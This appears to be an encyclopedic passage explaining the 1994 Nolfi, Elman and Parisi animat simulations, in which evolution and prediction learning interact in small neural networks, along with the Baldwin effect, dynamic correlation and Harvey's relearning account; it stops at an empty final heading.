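# Learning to predict and evolving to forage: the Nolfi, Elman and Parisi simulations

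## Evolution and learning as two separate processes

The Nolfi, Elman and Parisi simulations are computer experiments from the early 1990s on how learning within a lifetime affects evolution. *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (1994) reports the results. Stefano Nolfi, Jeffrey Elman and Domenico Parisi selected simulated animals for finding food, but had them learn a different task during life, predicting where the nearest food would appear to them next. Offspring inherited nothing their parents had learned. Even so, populations that learned became better at finding food, on average, than populations that only evolved.

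### Networks, backpropagation and genetic algorithms

Each simulated animal's brain is a small artificial neural network, made of a few simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds the products and passes on the sum, usually after compressing it into a fixed range. Suppose the unit that drives an animal's legs receives a signal of 1 from a "food ahead" sensor through a weight of 0.8, and a signal of 1 from a "wall ahead" sensor through a weight of −0.6. The sum is 0.2, so the animal moves forward slowly. If the second weight were −0.9, the sum would be −0.1 and the animal would stay still.

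If the wiring stays fixed, the list of weights completely describes the network. We can treat that list as a point in weight space, which has one dimension for every weight. Evolution and learning both move this point by changing the weights, but they are very different procedures.

Backpropagation, the standard way of training a network, needs a target, which is the output the network should have produced. The procedure compares the actual output with the target, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Each weight w becomes w − η ∂E/∂w, where E is the error (typically half the squared difference between output and target) and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. For example, a single connection with a weight of 0.9, an input of 1 and no squashing function gives an output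 of 0.9. If the target is 0.4, then ∂E/∂w is 0.5, and a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the weight to 0.85, which brings the next output slightly closer to the target. In a network with intermediate ("hidden") units, the procedure works back from the output error through the connections to find each weight's share of it, which is how backpropagation got its name.

A genetic algorithm needs no target, only a score, called the network's fitness. It repeatedly scores, selects, copies and mutates networks. For example, an experimenter might put ten networks in a world with food, count what each one eats in its lifetime, keep the best two, make five copies of each, and add small random numbers to a few weights in every copy. The experimenter then repeats the process with the new ten. Networks with useful weights leave more copies, without anyone having to work out which weights were responsible for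 a good score.

The two procedures differ greatly in how much information they use. A genetic algorithm gets one number per individual per lifetime, whereas, as Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, point out, the individual itself receives feedback through its sensors for as long as it lives. The computer scientist Peter Turney has a good illustration of what this is worth. In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* he imagines a learner that must sort examples into ten classes and wrongly puts one into class 3 when it belongs in class 8. A network under backpropagation receives the right answer, 8. A learner that works from scores alone finds out only that 3 was wrong. (Even that flatters the genetic algorithm, which has to make do with a total over many such answers.)

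### Why offspring do not inherit learning, and why it matters anyway

When evolution and learning are combined, an animal starts life with inherited weights, backpropagation changes them while it lives, and its fitness at the end determines whether it reproduces. This raises the question of whether its offspring should get the weights it inherited or the weights it had after learning.

In the Nolfi, Elman and Parisi simulations, offspring inherit the weights their parent had at birth, plus mutations, rather than the weights it had after learning. Inheriting the learned weights would fit the theory of the French naturalist Lamarck, who believed that an animal which stretches its neck to reach high leaves has offspring with slightly longer necks. Most biologists reject this theory, and *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, 1987) gives a computational reason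 to doubt that such inheritance could work in general. Writing a learned change back into the genes would mean running development and learning in reverse to find which genes would have produced the adapted brain. This is very hard because the path from genes to brain is complicated, nonlinear and partly random. In a toy simulation whose genes are the starting weights, however, the learned weights can simply be copied into the offspring. Some modellers do this, and *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) lists several cases.

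Learning can therefore affect evolution only through the score. It does not change an individual's genes, but it changes how well the individual performs, and so which genes reach the next generation. For example, two birds might hatch unable to open a nut. One has a beak and habits close enough to the right ones that it learns with a week's practice, while the other could practise for a year and still fail. The first bird leaves more chicks, so the genes that brought it close enough to the skill to learn it spread through the population.

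This is the Baldwin effect, named after the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896, the same year that Lloyd Morgan and Osborn independently had the idea. Turney complains that people working on evolutionary computation tend to remember only the half of it in which learning helps. The other half follows from the drawbacks of learning. An animal that is still learning performs worse than one that had the skill from the start, and an animal that never meets the right experience may learn the wrong thing or nothing. So if the environment stays the same for long enough, selection should favour birds that need less and less practice, until some hatch with the complete skill.

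Genetic assimilation, a term from the biologist Conrad Waddington, is the gradual replacement of a learned trait by an inborn one. Writers often equate it with the Baldwin effect. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) warn against this in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*. The distinction matters because learning can redirect evolution without genetic assimilation.

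Giles Mayley, who examined the conditions for assimilation in *No Pain, No Gain* (1996), found in later simulations that it depends on the disadvantages of having to learn and on how closely the space that learning searches matches the space that mutation searches. If the disadvantages are small, there is little selection pressure to replace learning. If a change that takes a few learning steps would take a long and unlikely series of mutations, selection may have no practical way to replace learning. *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) suggests that assimilation is far from the normal outcome. Its experiments evolved small programs whose output went to a learner that started afresh every generation and passed nothing on. Across 63 combinations of problem and learner, innate performance caught up with learned performance in four, and three of those were runs of ordinary genetic programming,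 in which success is innate by definition. In 44 the gap grew, as evolution kept producing programs that were better to learn from but no better by themselves. In 2014, Santos and colleagues could find no clear empirical evidence of Baldwin effects in living things, and the case for these effects rests heavily on simulations, especially one of them.

### Hinton and Nowlan's needle in a haystack

Hinton and Nowlan made their model extreme on purpose. A network has 20 possible connections, and only one of the 1,048,576 (2²⁰) patterns of present and absent connections is useful. The others are all equally worthless, so an almost correct network scores no better than a completely wrong one. Each connection has its own gene, which is 1 (present), 0 (absent) or ? (left to learning). The population has 1,000 members, and at the start half the genes are ?, a quarter 1 and a quarter 0. During life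 each individual gets up to 1,000 trials. On every trial it sets all its ? connections at random, and it stops if it hits the correct pattern. Fitness is 1 + 19(1,000 − g)/1,000, where g is the number of trials used, so it runs from 1 for an individual that never succeeds to 20 for one with every connection right at birth. If the correct pattern is all 1s, a single 0 rules out success. But an individual with ten 1s and ten ?s has a 1 in 1,024 chance on each guess, which gives it better than even odds over a lifetime, and one with only three ?s and no 0s needs about eight guesses. Learning therefore lets selection favour individuals with no wrong genes before all their genes are right, and favour them more as ?s are replaced by 1s. According to the summary in *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), the 0s have gone by about generation 20 and the genes have settled at roughly 55%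 1s and 45% ?s. *How to Shift Bias* gives an average fitness of about 11.6 after 50 generations, against an expected value of about 1 without learning.

Assimilation started and then stalled. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a few guesses will almost always settle the last few switches, so there is little pressure to fix them in the genes. This cannot fully explain the stall, because 45% of 20 genes is nine, and nine switches take around 500 guesses.

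A bigger problem is the claim that learning was necessary. Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that it could not, because mating would scramble a perfect individual's genes and leave it with fewer than one perfect child on average. Santos and colleagues calculated otherwise. In the model, a child takes its genes from one parent up to a random cut and from the other parent after it. A perfect parent with a random mate then has a perfect child with probability of about 1/19. Its fitness of 20 gives it 20 matings, so it can expect about 20/19 perfect children, slightly more than one, and the perfect genotype should spread. They also ran the model without learning 100 times, starting from equal numbers of 1s and 0s, and in 14 runs the perfect genotype took over within 150 generations. Evolution without learning was therefore unreliable,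 but it sometimes succeeded, and much of the model's fame had rested on the claim that it never did.

The idea that learning can reward partly correct genes holds despite this. But Nolfi and Floreano point out two simplifications that make it unclear whether the idea explains anything beyond the model.

First, the learning is random guessing, so it has no direction. The 500th guess is no more likely to be right than the first, and the individual gets no closer to the answer until it happens to land on it. The guesses sample combinations around the inherited genes, and trying a bad combination on the way to a good one does no harm. Backpropagation instead moves a network step by step along a particular path through weight space, and that path can lead steadily away from a good position as well as toward one.

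Second, learning and selection have the same target, because the pattern that makes an individual stop guessing also gives it more offspring. Hinton and Nowlan admit in a footnote that this assumes an organism can recognise the good network once it has it, and that this ability would have to exist before the Baldwin effect could begin.

### What an animal can learn from

Giving learning and selection the same goal makes for a clear demonstration, but it makes the experiment hard to interpret, because either process could have improved the skill. Renuka Nayak and Laura Fox, two students who later rebuilt the 1994 experiment with simulated robots, write in *Learning and Evolution in a Continuous Environment* that the separate effects cannot be disentangled.

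It is also unrealistic to give a simulated animal the correct answer. An experimenter can do so because the experimenter knows it, but a real animal that walks away from food just behind it gets no signal that it should have turned round. Nolfi and Floreano observe that natural environments do not usually provide such cues, and that natural selection is the only source of supervision for many living systems. Turney goes further and argues that no organism could have maximum reproductive success as its own goal, because it is too hard to tell whether any given action contributes to it. Animals pursue simpler things, such as sweet and fatty food, and whether these are decent substitutes for fitness depends on the animals' environment.

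The evolutionary task is what individuals are selected for, such as eating as much as possible in a lifetime. The learning task is what an individual learns to do during its life by changing its weights. The two tasks are the same in Hinton and Nowlan's model, but they can differ. Turney evolved a population in which each individual learned to classify examples accurately but was selected for how cheaply it classified them. "Lifetime objective" is a broader term for the quantity that learning improves within one life, whether or not it equals fitness. It was accuracy for Turney's learners, and it is something like pleasant taste for an animal that learns which foods taste good.

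Predicting its next sensory input is one objective an animal could learn from during its lifetime without a teacher. If an animal with food straight ahead turns left, the food will then be on its right. Had the animal predicted where the food would appear, it could have checked that prediction against what it sensed a moment later. The next sensory input therefore provides the target that backpropagation requires, and a new one arrives at every step of the animal's life.

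The prediction target doesn't indicate whether the animal should have turned left. A network could learn to predict the position of food very well without ever moving the animal towards it. If the connections used for prediction also help to choose movements, every improvement in prediction also changes how the animal moves, for better or worse. The 1994 simulation therefore raised the question of why such learning would make a population better at finding food, when selection isn't based on the predictions and offspring don't inherit what their parents learned.

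## The 1994 simulation: design and results

The simulation is small enough to rebuild from a page of instructions. Nolfi and Floreano give most of them in their 1999 review. The rest come from Carse and Oreland, two computer scientists at the University of the West of England who rebuilt the simulation in 2000. Their paper, *A Note on Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, adds the grid size, the length of life, the timing of new food, the learning rate and the size of mutations. They say that these main settings match the 1994 ones, but warn that small details may differ.

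### The world and the network

Each simulated animal, or animat, lives on a grid of 10 by 10 cells with ten randomly placed pieces of food. At each time step it can turn 90 degrees right or left, move one cell forward, or stay still. When it steps onto a cell that holds food, it eats the food automatically and its fitness goes up. New food appears every 50 actions, and a life lasts 5,000 actions. If each renewal brings the number of pieces back to ten, an animat that missed nothing would eat 1,000 pieces.

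The animat's network has four inputs. Two give the distance to the nearest piece of food and its angle from the direction the animat is facing. The other two encode the action the animat is about to take, with 00 for staying still, 01 for turning right, 10 for turning left and 11 for moving forward. The network gets no information about the other nine pieces of food and has no record of where the animat has been.

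The inputs feed seven hidden units, which feed four outputs. Two of the outputs predict the angle and distance at which the nearest food will appear once the animat has acted. The other two give the code for the action after that. Every output is a number between 0 and 1, so the simulation rounds the two action outputs to 0 or 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.90 mean "move forward", as do 0.51 and 0.52.

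If every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, the network has 56 connections. An animat inherits the weights of all of them, but learning changes only some:

| Connections | Number | Does mutation change them? | Does backpropagation change them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to hidden units | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden units to predictions | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden units to actions | 14 | Yes | No |

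The next sensor reading provides a target for the network's predictions but not for its actions, so backpropagation does not change the 14 hidden-to-action weights. They stay fixed throughout an organism's life and change only through mutation between generations.

### One time step

Suppose an animat has food three cells directly to its right and is about to turn right. If we count a full clockwise circle as 1 and divide distances by 10 (a scaling invented for this example), the sensors read 0.25 for the angle and 0.3 for the distance. The code for a right turn is 0 and 1, so the four inputs are 0.25, 0.3, 0 and 1.

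Suppose the network predicts an angle of 0.10 and a distance of 0.35, and the two action units give 0.51 and 0.90, which round to 11, the code for moving forward. The animat now makes its right turn. The food is straight ahead and still three cells away, so the sensors read 0 and 0.3. The predictions were too high by 0.10 and 0.05, and backpropagation uses these errors to adjust the weights. The inputs for the next step are 0, 0.3, 1 and 1. In that step, the animat moves forward while the network computes the action to follow.

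The network selected "move forward" before the animat had turned, when the food was still to its right. If the animat had been about to stay still, the sensor reading would have been the same, but the correct action for the following step would have been to turn right. To act well, the network therefore has to combine the position of the food with the action already under way. It needs the same combination to predict where the food will appear, so the two tasks, though different, call for some of the same information in the hidden units.

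Prediction is much easier when the animat stays still or turns than when it moves forward. If it stays still, nothing changes. If it turns, the distance stays the same and the angle shifts by a quarter circle. If it moves forward, both numbers change by amounts that depend on where the food is. For food d cells away at angle θ, one step forward changes the distance to √(d² − 2d cos θ + 1). For example, food three cells ahead and two to the right is 3.6 cells away at an angle of 34 degrees. After one step forward, it is 2.8 cells away at 45 degrees.

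Even with the best weights, the network will make some prediction errors. When an animat eats, the piece of food it was heading for disappears and the sensors switch to the next nearest piece, whose position the network could not have known. This happens more often to a good forager than to an animat that stands still, so standing still would help keep prediction errors low. Backpropagation does not push animats to do this, because it corrects the prediction for whatever action the animat took and does not select actions whose results are easier to predict.

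### How learning to predict changes movement

Learning can affect what the animat does because the predictions and the actions share the same hidden units. In the example above, suppose that one hidden unit had an activation of 0.60 and a weight of 1.5 to the unit that predicts the angle. That prediction was 0.10 too high. With the usual S-shaped squashing function and a learning rate of 0.2, backpropagation lowers this weight by 0.2 × 0.10 × (0.10 × 0.90) × 0.60, or about 0.001. It also lowers the weight from the fourth input to the hidden unit, by about 0.0006, so that the hidden unit will respond a little less strongly next time. (The error in the predicted distance makes its own small contribution, which the example leaves out.)

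One such change doesn't affect what the animat does, but a life has 5,000 steps, many of them similar, so the changes can add up. Suppose that after several hundred steps the hidden unit's activation in this situation has fallen from 0.60 to 0.55. The unit has a fixed weight of 2 to the first action unit, so the sum reaching the action unit has fallen by 0.10. If the sum was 0.05 before, it is now −0.05, and the output has fallen from 0.51 to 0.49. The output is now below the threshold, so the code changes from 11 to 01. The animat used to turn towards the food and then move forward. Now it turns towards the food and then turns right again, away from it, so it forages worse even though its predictions have improved.

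With different inherited weights, the same learning would help. If the fixed weight were −2 and the sum started at −0.05, the same fall in activation would raise the sum to 0.05 and change the code from 01 to 11. The animat would then walk to the food instead of making a useless second turn. So whether learning to predict helps or harms depends on the weights the animat was born with, including the 14 that learning never changes. The original explanation of the results, called dynamic correlation, is that selection favours starting weights from which learning to predict better also tends to improve foraging.

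### Selection and the comparison group

Each generation has 100 animats. At the end of their lives, the genetic algorithm ranks them by how much food they ate and makes five copies of each of the best 20, using the weights the parent had at birth. In each copy, it adds a random number between −1 and +1 to each of five randomly chosen weights. These 100 copies form the next generation.

Animats don't mate, so each has a single parent. The best animat and the twentieth best both leave five offspring, and the twenty-first leaves none, so the size of an animat's lead doesn't matter. Good lineages therefore spread very fast. If one animat's descendants keep taking the top places, there are 5 of them after one generation and 25 after two, and they fill the whole population after three.

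No parents survive into the next generation, and every offspring has five of its 56 weights mutated. This is a large change for such a small network, and on average slightly more than one of the five weights leads to an action unit. A population therefore always contains many animats that are worse than their parents.

For comparison, Nolfi, Elman and Parisi also evolved populations of animats whose inherited weights stayed fixed for life. Their networks can have the same layout, but the prediction outputs have no effect. This gives the comparison group a small advantage, because mutations to the 14 weights leading to the prediction units, about a quarter of all mutations, cannot affect behaviour. In a population that learns, those weights determine how backpropagation distributes the prediction errors among the hidden units, so a mutation there can make learning harmful. The populations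 that learned gathered more food on average, even though more of their mutations could do damage.

### Food eaten, on average and at best

Nolfi and his colleagues ran each version ten times. On average across the ten runs, animats in the learning populations ate more than those in the non-learning ones, and the difference is statistically significant from generation 25 onwards. Before that, any gap could be due to chance differences between runs. Nolfi and Floreano plot the two averages as curves but don't give the number of food items in their text.

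According to the abstract of Nolfi, Elman and Parisi's 1994 article, average fitness improved more with learning than without it, but peak fitness did not. Average fitness is the food eaten per animat across the whole population, including those that mutation has ruined. Peak fitness is the food eaten by the best animat of the generation. In a hypothetical example, five animats that do not learn eat 600, 500, 200, 100 and 100 pieces of food, and five that do learn eat 600, 550, 400, 250 and 200. The average is 300 without learning and 400 with it, while the peak is 600 in both populations.

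Carse and Oreland found the same pattern in 20 runs of each version. After 50 generations, the best animats that had evolved without learning ate 674 pieces on average, and the best that had evolved with learning ate 646. The difference is small compared with the standard deviations, which were 83 and 93. Both averages are about two thirds of the 1,000 pieces that would appear in a lifetime if every renewal brought the number back to ten. An animat that can sense only the nearest piece, and has to commit to each action one step ahead, may not be able to do much better. If so, the best animats in both versions were close to a ceiling, and their similar averages are weak evidence of how learning would affect the best individuals in a harder world.

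Prediction learning improved the performance of most of the population, but the best foragers were no better than those that evolved without it. An engineer who wanted one good robot controller would have gained nothing by adding prediction learning to this simulation, and would have used more computation.

Some later summaries don't mention that the 1994 finding concerned only the average. In their 1999 review, Nolfi and Floreano write that learning populations "displayed faster and higher fitness values across generations", although the curves they refer to show averages. A few paragraphs later they write that learning tends to have a positive effect on evolution even when the two tasks differ, and apparently whatever the learning task is. The abstract of Nolfi's *How learning and evolution interact* (1999) also describes the finding as a "beneficial effect on evolution", without this qualification.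 Nayak and Fox more carefully summarise it as a better increase in average ability to find food.

"Learning helps evolution" suggests that evolution with learning finds solutions that evolution alone would miss or reach later, as Hinton and Nowlan claimed about their own model. The 1994 result is compatible with the more modest possibility that evolution finds equally good animats with or without learning, and that learning makes their mutated offspring less bad.

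### Foraging within a lifetime

Nolfi and Floreano also report how foraging changed as the animats aged. They divide a life into 20 epochs, each 250 actions long if the epochs are equal. To measure how well an animat foraged at birth, the experimenters let it live for one epoch with learning switched off and counted the food it ate.

After the first few generations, animats that were learning to predict also became better at finding food during their lives. Animats in the first generation had the same network, world and learning procedure, but learning to predict did not improve their foraging. It began to help only once selection had acted on the starting weights. So although the two tasks need some of the same information, that overlap cannot explain the improvement by itself.

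Evolved animats improved early, foraging best within the very first epochs, and got worse again in the last part of their lives. The decline occurred because backpropagation adjusts the input-to-hidden weights only to reduce prediction errors. It keeps changing them after foraging has peaked, for as long as there are errors to reduce, and these changes eventually make the animat's movements worse.

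This decline can persist under selection because fitness is the total food eaten over the whole life. Suppose one animat eats 10 pieces of food in its first epoch, 25 in each of the next 14, and 20 in each of the last five, for a total of 460. Another eats 22 in every epoch, for a total of 440. The first was a much worse forager at birth and had declined by the end of its life, but it has a better chance of being among the best 20.

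Selection can therefore favor two kinds of animat, and the 1994 abstract mentions both. Some would have high fitness even without learning, while others forage poorly at birth but reach high fitness because they learn to predict. In a population without learning, an animat of the second kind would forage poorly all its life and probably leave no offspring.

### An inherited aptitude for prediction

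Evolution also affected learning. Nolfi, Elman and Parisi found that evolved animats predicted no better at birth than first-generation animats, but learned to predict better when given the same learning experience. They describe this as an innate predisposition to learn to predict the sensory consequences of movement.

Both groups needed the same experience because an animat's behavior affects how hard its prediction problem is. One of Nayak and Fox's robots showed a sharp fall in prediction error because it was stuck against a wall, where its sensor readings no longer changed. An unevolved animat that stays still or spins on the spot would also have an easy prediction problem, whereas an evolved one that keeps walking up to food and eating it has a hard one. If each animat had learned only from its own movements, the comparison would not have separated how well it learned from how predictable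 its experience was.

Selection improved how well the animats learned to predict, even though their fitness did not depend on prediction. This is consistent with how the network works. At birth, the quality of an animat's predictions has no effect on the food it finds, because the weights from the hidden units to the prediction units play no part in choosing an action. Selection therefore doesn't improve innate prediction. Once learning starts, these weights help determine how the hidden units change, which does affect foraging. Selection can then favour initial weights from which learning to predict also improves foraging, and some of these weights may also make learning to predict faster.

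Another, simpler possibility is that selection for foraging would produce useful hidden units even without learning, because choosing a good action requires units that combine the food's position with the current action. Backpropagation could then use these units for its predictions. The comparison between evolved and first-generation animats does not distinguish between the two accounts, because the evolved animats had undergone selection for foraging and selection with learning at the same time.

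### Why the learned skill did not become innate

Because the rules of the grid world never changed, the Baldwin effect should have made a learned skill inborn. An animat that could forage as well at birth as its parents did after learning would get more food in its earliest epochs. Yet Nolfi and Floreano report that this genetic assimilation was at best incomplete. Even evolved animats foraged worse at birth than after some learning.

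They offer two reasons, which correspond to Mayley's two conditions for assimilation. One is that the animats lost very little by having to learn, since they reached their best performance within the first few of their 20 epochs of life. If an animat ate half as much as it could in the first epoch and then foraged at full skill for the other 19, it would lose one fortieth of its possible food. Such a small loss would rarely decide which animats are among the best 20, so selection for innate skill would be weak.

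The other reason is that learning by backpropagation can change 42 weights at every step, each by a tiny amount and in a coordinated direction, while mutation makes large random changes to five weights. Mutation would need many lucky rounds to produce the same 42 adjustments, and the network would have to be good enough to survive selection after each round.

The design presents another obstacle to assimilation, because none of the inherited weights can switch learning off. Assimilation in the usual sense assumes that an animal born with a skill can keep it. In this simulation, an animat born with the best weights for foraging would make a prediction error at once, and backpropagation would start to move it away from those weights. The decline late in life shows that learning can carry an animat past its best foraging. An animat born with the skill would benefit only while the skill lasted,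 so one that started some way short of the best weights, but was close to them for most of its life, could end up with more food.

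## Two explanations: correlated surfaces and recovery from mutation

An animat that starts a little short of the best foraging weights benefits from learning only if learning moves its weights towards them. In the 1994 simulation, backpropagation works only to reduce prediction error, so it isn't obvious why it should usually move the weights in that direction. Nolfi, Elman and Parisi proposed that selection finds unusual starting weights from which learning to predict better also improves foraging. Inman Harvey, who worked on artificial evolution at the University of Sussex, thought the result didn't require unusual starting weights. In his view, mutation has moved most of the animats away from a good set of weights, and learning almost anything tends to bring them part of the way back.

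### Two surfaces over the same weights

We can picture weight space as a flat map, although it really has 56 dimensions. Two surfaces lie over this map. At each point, the height of the fitness surface is the amount of food a network with those weights would gather, and the height of the learning surface is how well the network would predict. Learning moves an animat uphill on the learning surface, but whether it also moves uphill on the fitness surface depends on where it starts.

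Nolfi and Floreano explain this with two individuals, a and b, which start far apart on the map but at the same height on the fitness surface. Suppose each would eat 12 pieces of food per epoch with its weights at birth. Around a, the two surfaces slope the same way, so as its predictions improve, a eats 15 pieces per epoch and then 20. Around b they slope differently, and b's intake falls to 8 as it learns. Without learning, a and b would be equally likely to reproduce, but because they learn, a leaves offspring and b does not. Most of these offspring start close to where a did, and over the generations the population gathers in places where the two surfaces slope the same way.

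Nolfi, Elman and Parisi call such a place a region of dynamic correlation. Within it, moves through weight space that improve performance on the learning task also improve performance on the evolutionary task, on average. The correlation is a property of the region, so the tasks themselves need not be similar. Rainfall and house prices have little to do with each other, but a large enough map will include districts where both rise towards the north-east. Dynamic correlation also doesn't imply that good predictors are good foragers. An animat can do both badly and still be in a dynamically correlated region, as long as getting better at one makes it better at the other.

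The idea has a simple mathematical form. Let F be fitness, P the prediction error and r the learning rate. The gradient of F, written ∇F, is the list of slopes that gives how fast F rises as each weight increases, and ∇P is the same list for P. Backpropagation changes the weights by −r∇P. For a small step, the change in fitness is each weight's slope multiplied by the change in that weight, added up over all the weights:

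ΔF ≈ −r (∇F · ∇P)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. For example, in a network with two weights, ∇P might be (2, 1) and r might be 0.01. If ∇F is (−3, 1), the inner product is −6 + 1 = −5, and one learning step raises fitness by 0.05. If ∇F is (3, −1), the inner product is 5, and the same step lowers fitness by 0.05. Learning helps wherever the inner product is negative, because fitness then rises in the direction that reduces prediction error.

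In the animats' network, only the 28 weights between the inputs and the hidden units contribute to this sum, because each of the other weights affects only predictions or only actions. In a network with random weights, the sum is as likely to be positive as negative, which fits the finding that learning to predict did not improve foraging in the first generation.

The formula applies only if F is smooth, and in this simulation it isn't. The simulation rounds the action outputs to 0 or 1, so most small changes to the weights don't change any action. On a 10 by 10 grid, the nearest food can be in at most 360 positions relative to the animat, and with four possible current actions that makes at most 1,440 situations. A network with fixed weights gives a fixed response to each situation, and its expected food intake changes only when a response changes. Carse and Oreland describe the resulting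 fitness surface as high plateaux and low plains with steep cliffs between them. ∇F is zero where the surface is flat and undefined at the cliffs, so the formula taken literally predicts nothing useful. It does work for a smoothed version of fitness, such as the average food intake of many networks with weights close to a given point. The slope of the smoothed surface gives the direction in which higher fitness is more common, and a path of 5,000 small steps is long enough for that to matter.

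An animat's fitness is also a total over its whole life, so some of the steps can go downhill. Nolfi and Floreano add that where the fitness surface has a small peak, selection should favour animats that start at a point below it from which learning takes them up and keeps them there for as long as possible.

The words "on average" make the explanation hard to refute, though. If a population that learns does well, one can always say afterwards that it must have been in a dynamically correlated region. To do more than redescribe the result, the explanation has to predict something else, such as what happens when animats from a population that has never learned start to learn.

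### Learning as information about future offspring

In 1996 Parisi and Nolfi also claimed, in a passage quoted by Carse and Oreland, that learning allows evolution "to look into the future". The argument is that an animat is selected for its own food intake, but the next generation's food intake depends on its offspring, which mutation places at different points around it in weight space. The score of an animat that doesn't learn reflects a single point, while the score of one that learns reflects the many points it passes through near its initial weights. If some of its offspring start among those points, its score also partly predicts theirs. Choosing parents by such scores should then work better than choosing them by performance at one point.

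Parisi and Nolfi themselves state the condition that at least some of the places learning visits must lie in the region that mutation explores. This condition is easy to meet in Hinton and Nowlan's model, where learning is random guessing, but backpropagation follows a single path. In a space of 56 dimensions, a random mutation has on average only 1/56 of its squared length along any given direction, so the offspring mostly land to the side of their parent's path. If the smoothed fitness surface is similar on either side of the path, the path still provides some information about the offspring, but it samples only a narrow part of the region around the parent.

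The claim is also hard to reconcile with the 1994 result. If learning made the selection of parents more accurate, the best foragers should eventually have improved along with the average. Only the average improved, although a ceiling may have hidden gains among the best animats. Harvey's explanation starts from this difference between the average and the best.

### Scattered copies of one elite

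Harvey published his alternative in a four-page note, *Relearning and Evolution in Neural Networks* (1996). As Carse and Oreland summarise it, the genetic algorithm selects so strongly that successful lineages quickly take over, and the population consists of near-copies of the current elite, each with a few mutated weights. Most of these mutations are harmful. If learning then moves the mutated weights back towards their old values, the average animat improves. The best score does not change, because the elite has no mutations to recover from.

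This explains the pattern in the results more directly than dynamic correlation does. However, it depends on learning to predict undoing random damage to foraging, which is a strange thing to expect. Harvey expected it because of his work with James Stone, also at Sussex, on how networks forget.

Hinton and Sejnowski noticed in 1986 that when a network has learned a set of associations and then partly lost them, retraining it on some of them also improves the others. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, reported a more surprising version, in which the retraining uses none of the old material. The title comes from their tongue-in-cheek analogy. Someone who has forgotten much of their French before an exam could expect to improve it by learning to ride a unicycle, provided the two skills use the same connections in the brain, which Harvey and Stone call implausible.

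### The circle argument

Suppose a network performs its original task perfectly with weights A, and a disturbance moves the weights to B, which lies on a circle around A. The network is then trained on an unrelated task, for which the ideal weights are C, and training moves the weights in a straight line from B to C. If the line cuts through the circle, the weights are for a while closer to A than they were at B, and the network gets better at the original task. If the line leads straight outwards, the network gets worse at it.

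When C lies inside the circle, every line from B to C goes inwards. When C lies outside, we can think of the circle as a planet and C as a spacecraft. A straight line to the spacecraft goes up into the sky if it starts on the side of the planet facing the spacecraft, and through the planet if it starts on the far side. Less than half of the surface is visible from any finite distance, so if B is a random point on the surface, training on the unrelated task is more likely than not to improve the old one.

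In two dimensions this isn't much of an advantage. If C is 1.41 times as far from A as B is, a quarter of the circle is visible from C and the chance of recovery is 75%. If C is very far away, the chance is barely above 50%. But networks have many weights, and the visible share shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. At the same 1.41 ratio, it is 15% in three dimensions and less than 1% in ten. It shrinks because two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Seen from A, nearly all the possible positions of B therefore lie about 90 degrees from the direction of C, outside the visible region, which stops short of 90 degrees.

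Harvey and Stone give the visible share in n dimensions as

R = ∫₀^θ sinⁿ⁻²φ dφ / ∫₀^π sinⁿ⁻²φ dφ

where θ is the angle, measured at A, between the direction of C and the edge of the visible region. Its cosine is the distance from A to B divided by the distance from A to C. The chance of recovery is 1 − R. Working this out for three of the distances they plot, and for 42 dimensions (the number of weights that learning can change in an animat) and 2,000, gives:

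| Distance of C from A, relative to B | 2 dimensions | 42 dimensions | 2,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 times | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5.13 times | 56% | about 90% | over 99% |
| 20.4 times | 52% | about 62% | about 99% |

Adding dimensions always makes recovery more likely, but a more distant C requires many more of them. Under the circle argument, an animat's recovery could be nearly certain or closer to a 50% chance, depending on how far away the best weights for prediction are, which the argument doesn't specify.

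The percentages are also the chances of any improvement, however small or brief. Nolfi and Floreano overstate Harvey's case when they write that the network is very likely to pass by its original position. When C is far away, the line passes only just inside the circle.

Harvey and Stone list several ways real training departs from the argument. Weights don't move in straight lines. If the disturbance came from training on another task, B isn't a random point on the circle. Many different settings of the weights may perform the new task perfectly, and training may move the network toward the nearest one. The disturbance may also be confined to fewer dimensions than the full space.

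The animats add a difficulty because mutation also disturbs their 14 action weights, a third of the 42 weights that affect foraging at birth. Learning cannot change these weights, though it may compensate for a bad mutation in them by changing the hidden units.

### The effect in a trained network

To test how well the argument holds in practice, Harvey and Stone trained a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs on 100 pairs of patterns, each a string of ten 0s and 1s. They then disturbed the network in one of two ways. In the first experiment, they trained it on five new pairs for 400 epochs (passes through the training set), which moved the weights a distance of about 7. In the second, they added a random vector of length 7 to the weights. In both experiments, they then trained the network on five further pairs for 50 epochs and tested it on the original 100 after each epoch.

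Each experiment used one original task and 20 sets of five pairs, with one run for every ordered choice of two different sets, or 380 runs in all. After the first epoch, performance on the original task had improved in 241 runs (63%) when the disturbance came from training, and in 248 (65%) when it was random. The share fell below half after the fifth epoch when the disturbance came from training, but stayed above half for all 50 epochs when it was random. Random disturbance resembles mutation more closely, so the result for random disturbance is the relevant one for the animats.

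The effect is therefore real but much weaker than the circle argument suggests. The network has about 2,000 connections, and in that many dimensions a 65% success rate would require C to be more than 100 times as far from A as B was, or over 700 units away. That is hard to believe when the initial weights all lay between −0.3 and 0.3. Harvey and Stone attribute the shortfall to their simplifying assumptions. The 380 runs also share a single original task and draw on the same 20 sets, so they provide less evidence than 380 separate networks would. The published graphs show how many runs improved, but not by how much.

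Geoffrey Hinton suggested to Harvey and Stone another way to look at it. When several quantities are measured with noise, moving all the measurements part of the way towards a fixed point can reduce the total squared error. This introduces a bias, since the fixed point is probably wrong, but it also shrinks the noise, which can more than make up for the bias. Training on a new task might do something similar to a network's outputs. Harvey and Stone mention this only as a possibility, but Harvey's later model of evolution involves the same trade-off between bias and noise.

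### What Stone and Jupp proved

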